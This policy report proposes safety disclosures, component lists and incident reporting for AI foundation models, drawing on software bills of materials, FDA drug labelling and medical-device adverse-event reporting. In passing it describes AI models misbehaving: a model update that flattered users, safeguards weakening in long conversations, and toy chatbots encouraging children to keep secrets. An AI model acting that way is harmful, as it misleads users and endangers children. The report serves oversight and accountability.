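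Problems can pass along these chains without the developer noticing. Anthropic found that an early version of Claude 4 repeated falsehoods that originated with Claude 3, because its training data included text from the web that Claude 3 had generated. The developers of OLMo 3, an open model, avoided using Meta's Llama models directly because of the Llama licence. Yet Hong and colleagues found that OLMo 3's training data included prompts that Llama 3.1 had rewritten several steps earlier in the chain.

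The method depends on what developers disclose. The map for OLMo 3 has 681 entries, while the one for GPT-4 has 38. GPT-4 may well have had as many ancestors, but OpenAI did not name them. Most agents run on closed models like GPT-4, so the maps are least complete for the models deployers most need to understand. Hong and colleagues relied on a single document for each source, so they may also have missed relationships that developers disclosed elsewhere.

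Even a complete map of which models descend from which would support weaker conclusions than an SBOM. Every copy of Log4j 2.14 contains the same faulty code, but a model that learned from another model's answers may pick up all or some of its flaws, or lose them in later training. If researchers discovered that one model encouraged children to keep secrets, they could use the map to decide which of its descendants to test first, but someone would still have to test them to find out whether they did the same.

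### What a list could settle about a toy

With a component list for each AI toy, the consumer group PIRG would have known which models it was testing, and OpenAI would have known whether the Alilo bunny ran on one of its models.

The list would have to be accurate, though. If FoloToy had written its own SBOM, it could have repeated its disputed claim that it was using GPT-5.1, and a digital signature would prove only who had made the claim.

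Unlike Apache, a provider that sells access through its own API knows who its customers are and can write to all of them without a list. But it often has no record of what they have built, and it cannot directly contact the schools and parents who use the products. Lists would help most at that end of the chain, and for downloaded or resold models, where the provider may know as little about its users as Apache did.

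### Hosted models have no file to check

A downloaded model fits the SBOM approach fairly well. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, the handbook for one of the two main SBOM formats, uses Alibaba's Qwen-7B as an example. The entry identifies the model by its Hugging Face address and a 40-character code for one exact version of its files, so anyone with a copy can check that it is the right one.

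A company that uses a model through an API never receives the model's files, so it has nothing to hash. The G7 guidance tells SBOM authors in that position to enter "unknown" for the hash. They can then identify the model only by the name and version the provider gives, which may not change when the model does. An SBOM for an application that used "chatgpt-4o-latest" would have read the same before and after the update that made the model flatter its users.

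The provider could publish a hash of the model's files, which would change if the provider retrained the model. But the hash would stay the same if the provider changed only the filter on its servers or the instructions it adds to each conversation, and either change could let more bad answers through. A useful identifier would have to cover everything on the provider's side that affects the answers, and customers would still need a notice explaining what had changed.

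Ordinary cloud software has a milder form of this problem. CISA acknowledges that such software changes so often that a new SBOM for every change could overwhelm both the supplier and the customer. It suggests letting customers fetch a current snapshot automatically. Each morning, a tutoring company could fetch a similar record for the model it uses, but only if the provider offered one.

### The same model can be safe in one product and unsafe in another

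SBOMs identify components, which is most of what is needed to respond to a flaw like the one in Log4j. An SBOM can show whether a product contains the faulty code, and an advisory can then settle whether an attacker can reach it. An AI model's behaviour depends on the deployer's instructions and filters and the length of the conversation, as well as its components. Friedman and Leiserson accept that their list cannot fully capture how a system behaves at a given moment.

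Suppose OpenAI had issued an advisory in August 2025 warning that GPT-4o's safeguards weaken in long conversations. A lookup would have flagged every toy that used the model. Kumma would have been at serious risk, while a toy with a memory as short as Miko 3's might have been nearly safe on the same model. Each toymaker would have had to test its own product to find out how serious the risk was.

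In ordinary software, a maker can already issue an advisory declaring that a flaw in a component does not affect its product. It can often support this by showing that the product never calls the faulty code. A company with a tutoring product built on a foundation model could only show that bad answers were rare in its tests, so an honest advisory would have to give the rate of bad answers and describe the test conversations used to measure it.

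### Flaws without numbers

Matching also relies on everyone using the same name for the same flaw. CVE-2021-44228 gave Apache, software makers, security tools and governments one label to search for. CVE numbers can cover security flaws in AI products, but no similarly widespread numbering system covers failures such as a model flattering a child or helping her keep a dangerous secret.

Researchers and companies therefore make up their own labels for behavioural failures. CAREBench describes some bad answers as "unsafe redirects", Anthropic describes similar behaviour in a system card, and a parent might complain that the tutor "said no and then told her anyway". Software could not match these descriptions, even though they may refer to the same fault. The G7's list has an element for links to databases of known vulnerabilities, but it will be of little use for behavioural failures until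 someone builds a database of them.

Flaws in AI models would be harder to number than flaws in software. Apache could identify the faulty feature in Log4j's code and the versions that contained it. But nobody can locate the part of a model that makes it flatter people, and the flattery may appear in 2% of conversations with one version and 6% with the next. Instead of identifying faulty code, the database entry would need to specify a test, with a fixed set of conversations, a rule for marking the answers, and a failure rate above which a product counts as affected.

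## How do drug labels tell prescribers about risks?

In the United States, a drug's prescribing label explains to doctors and pharmacists what the drug is for, who should not take it and what harm it can do. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the exact text before the drug goes on sale. A model provider's system card contains some of the same kinds of information about a model, but the provider alone decides what to include and where to put it.

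### A document arranged for a decision

Federal regulations fix the headings on a drug label and their order. eCFR's *Requirements on content and format of labeling for human prescription drug* lists them. In the labels of newer drugs, contraindications are always in section 4 and use in children in section 8.4, so a doctor who knows one of these labels can find the same entry in the others. Labels for older drugs open with the drug's chemical description and pharmacology. FDA's *Prescribing Information Resources* explains that since 2006, labels for new drugs have opened with a short summary called Highlights, followed by sections ordered by clinical importance.

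The table shows the main safety sections and what the Code of Federal Regulations (2017) requires each to contain. It leaves out dosage, which comes between indications and contraindications.

| Section of the label | What the maker must write | Nearest equivalent for foundation models |
|---|---|---|
| Boxed warning, if the FDA requires one | The gravest risks, with a summary of at most 20 lines in Highlights | No standard place |
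| Indications | Uses that good clinical trials support | Intended uses, with no trials required |
| Contraindications | Situations where the risk clearly outweighs any benefit | Forbidden uses in the usage policy |
| Warnings and precautions | Serious hazards, how to reduce them and what to monitor | Remarks scattered through the system card |
| Adverse reactions | Harms that the drug probably causes, with rates | Failure rates on the provider's own tests |
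| Interactions | Drugs and foods that alter the effects, with instructions | No standard place |
| Specific populations | Pregnancy, breastfeeding, children, people of 65 and over | OpenAI's tests for users under 18 |

For harms seen in clinical trials, the maker normally has to give the rate among people who took the drug alongside the rate in a comparison group, often people on a placebo. If 12% of patients on a drug had headaches and 10% of those on a placebo did (invented figures), the drug probably accounts for about two percentage points. Harms found after the drug went on sale go in a separate list.

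The rules also cover what to write when there is nothing to report. If the maker knows of no contraindications, section 4 must state "None". If nobody has shown that the drug is safe and effective in children, section 8.4 must ordinarily state that "Safety and effectiveness in pediatric patients have not been established." A system card that leaves out children aged 7 to 11 does not include a similar statement about them.

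### Changing a label after approval

The maker has to correct the label when new evidence makes it inaccurate. Under eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (new drug application), most wording changes, including removing a warning, need the FDA's approval first. But a maker can generally add or strengthen a warning in the full text as soon as the FDA receives its application for the change, and the agency reviews the change afterwards.

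The FDA (2008) limited this fast route to changes based on newly acquired information and enough evidence that the drug causes the harm. The evidence doesn't have to be conclusive, and a new analysis of old data can count as newly acquired information. Since 2007 the FDA has also been able to order label changes, often after reports of harm. In a recent example from DIA Global Forum's *Around the Globe*, pain medicines received a new boxed warning about addiction and overdose.

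A doctor who has prescribed a drug for years may never reread its label, so manufacturers and regulators also send letters about new risks. *How direct healthcare professional communications are operationalised*, a study of Irish doctors and pharmacists, recommends reinforcing these letters with alerts that doctors would see in the patient's electronic record while prescribing.

For some of the riskiest drugs, the FDA requires restrictions on use as well as information. A maker may have to ensure that only certified doctors prescribe the drug, only certain pharmacies dispense it, or every patient joins a register. According to *Patient and Caregiver Experiences With and Perceptions of Risk Evaluation and Mitigation*, 51 drugs or drug classes had such restrictions in January 2021, but researchers knew little about whether the restrictions made treatment safer.

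### Who has to keep the label current?

In April 2000, Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a clinic with a migraine. A physician assistant tried to inject Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug made by Wyeth, directly into a vein, but the drug reached an artery and caused gangrene. Doctors amputated her hand and then her forearm.

Phenergan's label warned that the drug could cause gangrene if it entered an artery. Giving the drug through a drip almost eliminates this danger, but the label did not specifically warn about injecting it directly. Wyeth, the manufacturer, argued that it could not be at fault because the FDA had approved the wording. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument by six votes to three in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), holding that a manufacturer "bears responsibility for the content of its label at all times". Levine had presented evidence of at least 20 earlier amputations,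 and Wyeth could have used the fast route to add a stronger warning.

The Court also put the duty on the manufacturer because the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, and manufacturers had better access to information about their own products. The FDA had approved Wyeth's label, but its approval did not make the label adequate. According to the trial court, neither the FDA nor Wyeth had given more than passing attention to the choice between direct injection and a drip.

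Two years later, the Court reached a different result for generic drugs, the cheaper copies that other companies make. Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy had taken generic metoclopramide, a stomach drug, for several years and developed tardive dyskinesia, a severe neurological disorder. Studies had found the disorder in up to 29% of people who took the drug for that long. In *PLIVA, Inc. v. Mensing* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court held five to four that the generic makers could not have strengthened the warning on their own. Federal law required their labels to match the brand-name drug's label, so they could not use the fast route or send doctors a letter with a new warning. They could only ask the FDA to get the wording changed for everyone. In a later case, the Court noted that a generic maker could not redesign the drug either, according to Justia's summary of *Mut. Pharma. Co. v. Bartlett*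 (2013).

The majority accepted that the difference between the two rulings "makes little sense" from the patients' point of view. The dissenting justices pointed out that generics made up 75% of prescriptions, and that between a third and a half of generic drugs no longer had a brand-name version on the market. For those drugs, the company that had been responsible for the label's wording had left the market.

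In 2013, the FDA proposed letting generic makers use the fast route to change labels before approval, but it dropped the idea in its *Withdrawal of Proposed Rule on Supplemental Applications Proposing Labeling Changes* (2018). Supporters had argued that doctors would hear about new dangers sooner. Opponents answered that generic makers often lack the data to judge a risk, that versions of the same drug could carry different warnings, and that lawsuits would raise prices. If the brand-name drug is no longer sold, a generic maker can still propose new wording, but it has to wait for approval.

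### Resellers and modified models

Like a generic drug maker, a cloud reseller such as Amazon Bedrock sells something that another company designed and tested. Amazon does not need a regulator's permission to warn its customers about a model, but it may not know enough to do so. When a Claude model runs on Bedrock, Anthropic has the test results but only Amazon can see the traffic, so neither is well placed to write a full warning alone. Generic drug makers cannot change the warning, but they at least have to collect reports of harm and pass them to the FDA.

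A company that modifies a model has less right to rely on the original's documentation. Under the FDA's rules, a maker that changes a drug's active ingredient can't add the new drug to the old approval. The EU's Code of Practice is more lenient. A company that fine-tunes a model has to document only the modification, so it could leave out any side effects on the model's refusals.

A provider might also stop studying a model whose weights it published years ago, even though thousands of copies remain in use. Deployers using those copies would be like doctors prescribing a generic drug whose brand-name version is no longer sold, but they would have no equivalent of the FDA to which they could propose new wording.

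### Do warnings change what doctors prescribe?

Safety warnings reduce prescribing on average. The University of Sydney's *International study reveals how drug safety advisories affect* (2022) summarises research on warnings issued between 2009 and 2015, using data from Australia, Canada, Denmark, the UK and the US. The research found population-wide reductions in the use of the drugs named in the warnings.

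A fall in a drug's total use does not show that the right patients stopped taking it. After European regulators changed the label of diclofenac, a painkiller risky for people with heart disease, fewer such patients started taking it in Denmark, England, the Netherlands and Scotland. The fall was immediate, but *Impact of EU regulatory label changes for diclofenac* found that some patients with contraindications still received the drug. In a more troubling case, two patients, Mensing and Demahy, took metoclopramide for years as their doctors had prescribed, although its package insert had stated by the mid-1980s that treatment for longer than 12 weeks "cannot be recommended".

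Two Spanish studies of fast-acting fentanyl, a powerful opioid, suggest that a warning alone can have little effect. *Changes in the consumption of immediate-release fentanyl between 2018 and 2022* found that a first alert in Tenerife had only a limited effect over the following year, whereas stricter measures in 2019 and 2021 reduced use immediately and substantially. In Valencia, prescriptions for non-cancer pain, for which the drug is not approved, fell from about 1,800 to 1,400 a week between 2015 and 2018. *Impact of Three Safety Interventions Targeting Off-Label Use of Immediate-Release Fentanyl* links the fall to two programmes in which the region reviewed patients' medication. The second also made such prescriptions harder to write, but its effect ended when the programme did. Prescribing began to rise after a national safety warning, probably because that programme had ended and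 not because of the warning.

Events such as news coverage or a rival drug can also change prescribing. *Impact of Safety-Related Regulatory Action on Clinical Practice*, an older review of 50 articles, found none that could rule out such influences. Of the 50 articles, 33 concerned just three drugs or drug groups.

Better layout helps people find information, but there is less evidence that it prevents harm. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* reviewed research on leaflets and package inserts. Redesigning them around their readers made facts easier to find, and replacing words such as "common" with numbers stopped people from overestimating risks. But none of the studies that directly compared designs showed fewer medication errors or hospital admissions. A fixed order of sections would probably help a tutoring company find the one on children,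 but the company would still have to act on the information.

### When doctors override the alert

Many hospitals now use software that warns doctors as they prescribe. If a doctor orders two drugs that interact badly, the software interrupts with an alert, which the doctor can accept or override. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) counted 7,098 such alerts at a Saudi hospital in 2020, of which doctors overrode 92.2%.

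*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports an even higher override rate for allergy alerts. Clinicians overrode 98.9% of 101,492 alerts in 2023, including 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was life-threatening. Patients with alerts had an average of 11 each, and the most common reaction behind an overridden alert was itching.

A doctor can override an alert and still follow its advice. In the Saudi hospital, the most common reasons for overriding were that the doctor would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). The doctors picked these reasons from a menu, which doesn't prove that they followed through, but many may have used the information without changing the drug.

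Doctors pay more attention to alerts that fit the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined 2,361 alerts for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Doctors overrode 37% of the alerts overall. They overrode 60% when the patient had already had a drug of this kind, and the rate for other patients works out to about 4%. The hospitals and alerts differed too much to attribute all of the greater attention to genetics, but *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* also lists low clinical relevance as a cause of overrides, along with poor design and inconsistent databases.

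Deployers are likely to behave the same way. A company that runs an AI tutor and receives every notice about the underlying model, most of them about coding or weapons, will soon stop reading them. It may also dismiss a relevant warning because the tutor has worked well for a year. That is weaker evidence than a patient's history with a drug, because the tutor may have run on an earlier version of the model for most of that year.

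### How far does the comparison hold?

Drugs and models differ most in how often they change. A maker that wants to alter a drug's formula generally needs the FDA's approval before selling the new version, so the label still describes the drug being sold. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's behaviour within two days and kept the name. A label for a model would have to identify the exact version, and the provider would have to review the label at every update. The drug rules are useful here because they require Highlights to list recent major changes to the label, with dates, for at least a year.

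Drug makers also test for specific uses, while people use a foundation model for almost anything. But doctors often prescribe drugs for unapproved uses too, as they did with fentanyl in Valencia. The FDA can require a warning about such a use if it is common and carries a significant risk. A similar rule could require Google to warn toymakers about known dangers to children, even though Google bars them from using Gemini.

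Rates of harm are harder to carry over from drugs to models. A drug's rate comes from trials in people who took it much as patients would, but a model's failure rate depends heavily on the deployer's instructions and filters. A single figure for "unsafe answers to children" would mislead most of the companies that read it. Comparisons still help. Anthropic's results with and without its claude.ai instruction are more useful together than either column alone, much as a drug's rate is more useful beside the placebo's.

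Another difference is that prescribers have years of training and can lose their licence, whereas almost anyone can open a developer account. Trained doctors still miss contraindications and override alerts, so a toymaker with no safety staff will probably do worse with a similar document. This is a good reason to keep the document short, put the most serious limits first, and not rely on it alone to protect children.

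Several features of drug labels could also work for foundation models. Providers could all use the same section order, so that deployers could compare two models section by section. They could also list the groups they have tested and write "not established" for the rest, which requires no new tests. Contraindications would work if they described situations and gave reasons. For example, a toymaker would learn far more from "Do not use in conversations of more than 50 messages with children, because refusals weaken" than from a general duty to keep minors safe.

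No regulator approves the wording of a model's documentation as the FDA does for drug labels, and one would struggle to review a new version every few weeks. Levine's case suggests that approval is not the most important part, since the FDA had approved Phenergan's label and it was still inadequate. But a named company had a duty to correct that label. For a model on the provider's own API, that company should be the provider, which runs the tests and controls the updates. For a resold, fine-tuned or downloaded model, the documentation would have to name whoever has taken over that duty, or state that nobody has.

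## How do reports of drug and device harm travel back to the maker?

A drug maker can correct a drug's label only if it learns how the drug affects patients after sales begin. Clinical trials usually involve too few people to reveal rare harms, so makers and regulators rely on adverse event reports. Each report records that a patient was harmed while using a product, whether or not the product caused the harm. The FDA handles about 6 million reports a year, covering drugs, medical devices, vaccines, food and cosmetics.

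Drug makers must report harm from their products, but doctors can choose whether to. For medical devices, hospitals must report too, usually to the maker. This duty on hospitals is the closest existing precedent for requiring deployers to tell a provider when its AI model causes problems.

### One report of liver damage

Suppose a woman starts taking a new migraine drug and six weeks later goes into hospital, where doctors find that some of her liver tissue has died. Her doctor suspects the drug but knows that she also takes a lot of paracetamol, which can damage the liver. Neither of them has to report the case, but the doctor can report it to the FDA through its MedWatch programme or to the drug's maker.

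Once the maker hears of the case, eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* legally requires it to review the report, whatever the source. An event counts "whether or not considered drug related", so the maker cannot dismiss the case by blaming the paracetamol.

The deadline depends on whether the event is both serious and unexpected. Serious events include death, a hospital stay and lasting disability. An event is unexpected if the label doesn't list it, or lists only something milder or vaguer. If the migraine drug's label mentions raised liver enzymes but not the death of liver tissue, the woman's injury is unexpected. A maker that learned of it on 3 March would have 15 calendar days, until 18 March, to report it to the FDA. Other events go into periodic reports, which makers send every quarter for the first three years after approval and then once a year.

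The maker must also investigate the urgent cases promptly, send the FDA anything new within another 15 days, and keep a record of failed attempts to find out more. The report has fields for the patient's age and weight, the dose, the lot number and any other medicines. Another field records whether the problem eased when the patient stopped taking the drug and returned when she started again, which would help to separate the drug's effects from those of the paracetamol.

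A distributor whose name is on the label can pass serious cases to the maker within five days instead of reporting them to the FDA. A similar rule would suit a cloud reseller such as Amazon Bedrock, whose customers may have no contact with the company that made the model.

The rules give some protection to people who report. The maker replaces the patient's name with a code, and the FDA does not release the names of patients, doctors or hospitals. Filing a report is not an admission that the drug caused the harm. A maker that fails to report can lose its approval to sell the drug.

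An AI provider could not simply copy the 15-day rule. The rule depends on a list of known harms, and without a similar list of a model's known failures, nobody could tell whether a reported failure was unexpected.

### What the databases hold

The FDA codes drug reports in a standard medical vocabulary, so that software can count similar cases together even if doctors describe them differently.

The drug database receives more than two million reports of adverse events and medication errors a year, according to European Pharmaceutical Review. For devices, FDA's *MDR Data Files* lists 2.89 million records for 2025, more than three times as many as in 2015. One report can involve several devices, so the number of records doesn't exactly match the number of reports. The increase doesn't prove that devices have become more dangerous, because hospitals may be using more of them or makers may be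 reporting more diligently.

In August 2025 the FDA began publishing drug reports daily instead of quarterly, so the public can now see them much sooner. In March 2026 it launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single platform meant to replace seven databases that together cost about $37 million a year to run. The FDA planned to move device reports there by the end of May, but in July it still described the move as upcoming.

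Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) explains that makers' reporting duties have not changed, but the law firm expects companies to get more questions from outsiders now that the data is easy to search. Faster publication does not help with harm that nobody has reported.

### Twenty reports out of 400

Reviewers use statistics to choose which pairs of drug and harm deserve a closer look. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio, which compares how often a harm appears in reports on one drug with how often it appears in reports on all other drugs.

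Say the FDA has 400 reports on the migraine drug, of which 20 mention liver injury. Of 100,000 reports on all other drugs, 1,000 mention it. The ratio is

(20 ÷ 400) ÷ (1,000 ÷ 100,000) = 5% ÷ 1% = 5.

If liver injury were as common in the migraine drug's reports as in the rest, there would be about four such reports instead of 20. That is a ratio of about 5, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3.2 to 7.7, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Reviewers would have good reason to read the 20 reports, remove duplicates and look for other causes.

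The ratio does not measure the risk of taking the drug, because the 400 are reports and not patients. Twenty injuries among 10,000 patients would be one in 500, while 20 among 10 million would be one in 500,000, and the ratio would be 5 either way. It can also change when the number of injured patients stays the same:

| What happens | Reports of liver injury | All reports on the drug | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
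| Original case | 20 | 400 | 5 |
| After a news story, doctors report 20 older cases | 40 | 420 | 9.5 |
| The drug also prompts 1,600 reports of a rash | 20 | 2,000 | 1 |

In the last row, the rash hides the liver signal completely. Conversely, a harmless drug can have a high ratio if doctors mostly give it to people who already have liver disease.

The FDA publishes potential signals of serious risk in the quarter when it first identifies them, but its evaluation has no fixed length, and a strong warning can take much longer. The label of metoclopramide, the stomach drug in Gladys Mensing's case, mentioned tardive dyskinesia in 1985, but the FDA did not order a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, until 2009. A delay this long is not typical.

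### Most harm goes unreported

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) gives the best-known estimate of how much these systems miss. It reviews 37 studies from 12 countries that looked intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached a reporting system. In the median study, 94% of the reactions had not been reported to one.

The studies varied too much to correct for underreporting by multiplying the number of reports by 17. The middle half of their estimates of the share of cases that went unreported ran from 82% to 98%. If 82% of liver injuries went unreported, 20 reports would represent about 110 injuries. If 98% did, they would represent 1,000.

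Doctors do not reliably report even serious harm. In studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median share of cases that went unreported was 85%. Hazell and Shakir wrote when online reporting was fairly new and called for research on whether it would help.

Newer evidence on devices is not encouraging. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health professionals and found that about 45% had come across an adverse event involving a device, but only about 17% had ever reported one. Results varied widely across the surveys and relied on memory, so these figures do not measure the rate of under-reporting.

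Better forms may solve only part of the problem, because a shorter form won't persuade a doctor who thinks she needs proof before she reports. In *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023) note that their 2009 review found under-reporting strongly related to what professionals knew and believed about reporting.

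### Counting the patients who were fine

Reports cannot give a rate of harm because they leave out the people who took the drug without trouble. In 2007, Congress called for a system that could help fill that gap, and the FDA built Sentinel, which searches insurance claims and health records. Researchers can use such records to count everyone who took a drug. In an invented example, 40 of 200,000 patients on the migraine drug go into hospital with liver injury, against 20 of 200,000 similar patients on an older drug, so the risks are 0.02% and 0.01%. Researchers can then compare groups of patients instead of counts of reports, though they still have to allow for differences between the groups.

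Device researchers sometimes depend on the maker for usage figures. *Real-World Medical Device Reports of SpaceOAR Hydrogel Spacer*, a study of a gel that doctors inject to protect the rectum during radiotherapy, used yearly sales data from the manufacturer. An editorial accompanying a 2025 study in The BMJ called for actively monitoring devices through routine health records, with reports as a useful addition.

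AI companies start with an advantage in calculating failure rates. A provider can count every request on its own API, and a tutoring company can count every conversation. But the provider may not know which requests come from children, so it would need the tutoring company's figures to calculate a rate for them.

### Hospitals have to tell the maker

Since the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990, US hospitals have had to report deaths and serious injuries involving medical devices. FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* applies the same duty to nursing homes and to outpatient and surgical centres, but not to physicians' offices.

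| Who reports | What happened | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Suspected device-related death | The maker and the FDA | 10 working days |
| Hospital | Device-related serious injury | The maker, or the FDA if the maker is unknown | 10 working days |
| Hospital | Malfunction without death or serious injury | Voluntary | None |
| Maker | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to lead to either if it happened again | The FDA | 30 calendar days |
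| Maker | Event that needs urgent action to protect public health | The FDA | 5 working days |

Hospitals normally report serious injuries only to the device's maker, which can examine the device and compare the case with others. The maker then reports to the FDA. Hospitals do not have to prove that the device was at fault.

The reporting system is weak at capturing near misses. If an infusion pump gives the wrong dose and a nurse notices in time, the hospital doesn't have to report it. If the maker learns of the malfunction, it must report it if a recurrence could kill or seriously injure someone, but it may never learn of it.

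In the tutoring example, the school is most like the hospital, since it uses a product that somebody else built. The tutoring company also resembles the hospital because it depends on another company's model, but it resembles the device maker too, because it sells its own product and receives complaints from schools and parents. Device makers must keep a file of complaints and evaluate each one to decide whether they must report it. The tutoring company could reasonably do the same before writing to the provider.

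The exemption for physicians' offices would be harder to apply to AI. It spares small practices some paperwork, but a similar one for small AI deployers could excuse a toymaker with no safety staff from reporting, and providers should hear about failures at that kind of company.

### Makers that report late

Sending reports through the maker gives it a chance to sit on them. The 2025 BMJ study compared the date when makers said they had learned of an event with the date when the FDA received the report. It covered 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022, and BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* gives the main results:

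| When the FDA received the report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days, as the law requires | 3,146,957 | 71% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Dates missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

BMJ Group's headline figure of more than 1.2 million reports that missed the deadline includes reports with missing or invalid dates, some of which may have been on time. The study found about 600,000 reports that were definitely late, or 16% of those with usable dates. Two thirds of the late reports were more than six months old when they arrived. They included 1,004 reports of deaths.

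Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. Reports on the highest-risk devices were late more often than those on the lowest-risk ones (22.4% against 6.9%). The researchers could not establish why makers were late or whether the delays harmed patients. But most reports arrived on time, which suggests that the deadline is realistic.

That deadline is also generous compared with the EU's, where device makers have 15 days to report most serious incidents, 10 days for deaths and two days for a serious threat to public health, according to *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*.

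A maker may have a strong reason to delay passing on reports that point to an expensive fault. Philips recalled more than 15 million breathing machines and ventilators in 2021 because foam inside them was breaking down. A newspaper investigation found that the company had accumulated thousands of reports before it told the FDA, according to MedTech Dive. The BMJ researchers want the FDA to send warning letters and follow up on them.

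An AI provider could face the same temptation if deployers reported only to it. The most serious reports would be harder to ignore if deployers also sent them to someone else, as hospitals do with reports of deaths.

### Why AI devices rarely appear

Some medical devices already use AI, for example to read scans or estimate the risk of a disease. Makers and hospitals have the same reporting duties for these devices as for others, but the reports contain little information about how the AI behaves.

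*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found only 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 for 823 AI devices. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them. The paper warns against concluding that these two were the worst, since their makers may have been more conscientious about reporting.

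None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, 73% did not record whether the reporter was a health professional, and 32% had no date. Most reports on other devices also lacked a location, but location matters more for AI because an AI device may work well in one hospital and badly in another with different patients.

The categories were not much help either. Both reports labelled as deaths described deaths that the patients' families did not link to the device. In another case, a maker reported a missed heart problem as an injury and later found that an analyst, not the software, had made the mistake.

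The most basic difficulty, which better forms would not fix, is that a single case often cannot show that an AI system is faulty. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the estimate may still be right, because it left a 20% chance of that. But if the device gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly wrong, even though no single patient's record would prove it.

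The same is true of the tutor. When the invented model's rate of bad answers rose from 2% to 6%, each bad answer looked like a mistake the old version sometimes made. A parent who saw one could report it, but only someone counting answers would see that bad ones had become three times as common.

Doctors may also stop using an AI tool that doesn't help them. They have no reason to report it as a malfunction, so the maker may never learn that it didn't help. Babic and colleagues propose that makers send the FDA quarterly updates on changes to training data and conditions of use, along with checks on how the device performs for different groups of patients.

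A larger study suggests that reports are informative but often absent. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched for 903 AI devices in the FDA's database and in safety notices from 18 European countries, and found nothing for 826 of them. Makers had recalled half of the 16 devices that appeared in both sources, but under 3% of the 826 that appeared in neither. Yet those 826 included 22 of the 43 recalled devices, so anyone relying on these sources would have had no warning of about half the recalls. Ren and colleagues matched devices by name and may have missed some reports.

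They also found that problems with how people used a device were associated with a higher risk of recall, though the size of the effect is very uncertain because there were only 43 recalls. A device can work as intended and still do harm in a setting its maker did not have in mind, much as GPT-4o did inside a teddy bear.

### A surgical tool before and after its AI update

The TruDi Navigation System, which guides surgeons during sinus operations, shows how hard it is to interpret reports after a product changes. Its maker, Acclarent, added AI in 2021, about three years after the system went on sale. Until then, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards, the agency received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, according to Aaj News' *AI-enhanced medical device faces scrutiny after injury reports* (2026), which carried a Reuters investigation.

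Two stroke patients have sued, alleging that TruDi's AI contributed to their injuries. According to Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, says the reports show only that surgeons were using it when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links it to the injuries.

Integra is right that the reports cannot prove the AI was to blame. Surgeons may have used the system far more often after 2021, or become more willing to report problems. But an increase from eight reports to at least 100 after a major update is a good reason to investigate. An investigator should first ask for the number of operations before and after the update, which the reports don't include.

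### What a reporting system for models could borrow

The most useful feature of the drug and device rules is that a doctor or hospital can report a suspicion, and the maker has to look into it. The tutoring company would be in a similar position to the doctor or hospital, because it can see that a child received a bad answer but not whether the model, the provider's filter or its own instruction caused it.

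The threshold for reporting harm would have to be lower than it is for hospitals. An AI tutor that encourages a child to keep secrets may cause no visible injury at the time, so a duty limited to death and serious injury would miss it. But 100 bad answers a month would be too many to investigate one by one. Drug makers handle a similar problem by reporting serious and unexpected cases quickly and the rest in batches.

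Software could fill in much of the form. The tutoring company's system already has the time, the length of the conversation and the name of the model it requested, so nobody should have to type them. This would avoid some of the gaps that Babic and colleagues found and leave staff to describe what went wrong.

Protecting the reporter would be harder than in medicine. A statement that a report is not an admission of fault would help with lawsuits, but a deployer also depends on the provider for its product. OpenAI suspended FoloToy after a consumer group exposed Kumma's answers. A toymaker that found the same fault itself might keep quiet unless it knew it would not lose access to the model for reporting the problem promptly.

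## What should a provider disclose when it releases a model?

Before the tutoring company launches its product, it has to decide whether to use a particular model, how to instruct it, what to filter and what to test. A release disclosure is the safety information a provider gives deployers for these decisions. It can be far shorter than a system card because it needs to include only facts that could change what a deployer does. For example, the tutoring company needs to know how often the model agrees to keep a child's secrets, since that could affect all of these decisions, but it doesn't need to know the model's number of parameters.

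Eight fields would cover most of what a deployer needs: the exact version, the intended and unsuitable uses, the conditions of each test, the failure rates, the provider's safeguards on each access route, the settings that weaken them, the safeguards the deployer must add, and anything unknown or withheld.

### The exact model and its uses

Deployers need the version field to know which model to request and whether the test results apply to it. A family name such as "GPT-4o" is not enough, since OpenAI changed that model's behaviour and kept the name. The field should give a dated version that customers can request and the version of any server filter that ran during the tests. The disclosure also needs its own version number, because providers correct their figures after launch. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft standard from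 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires that number in its default template for models.

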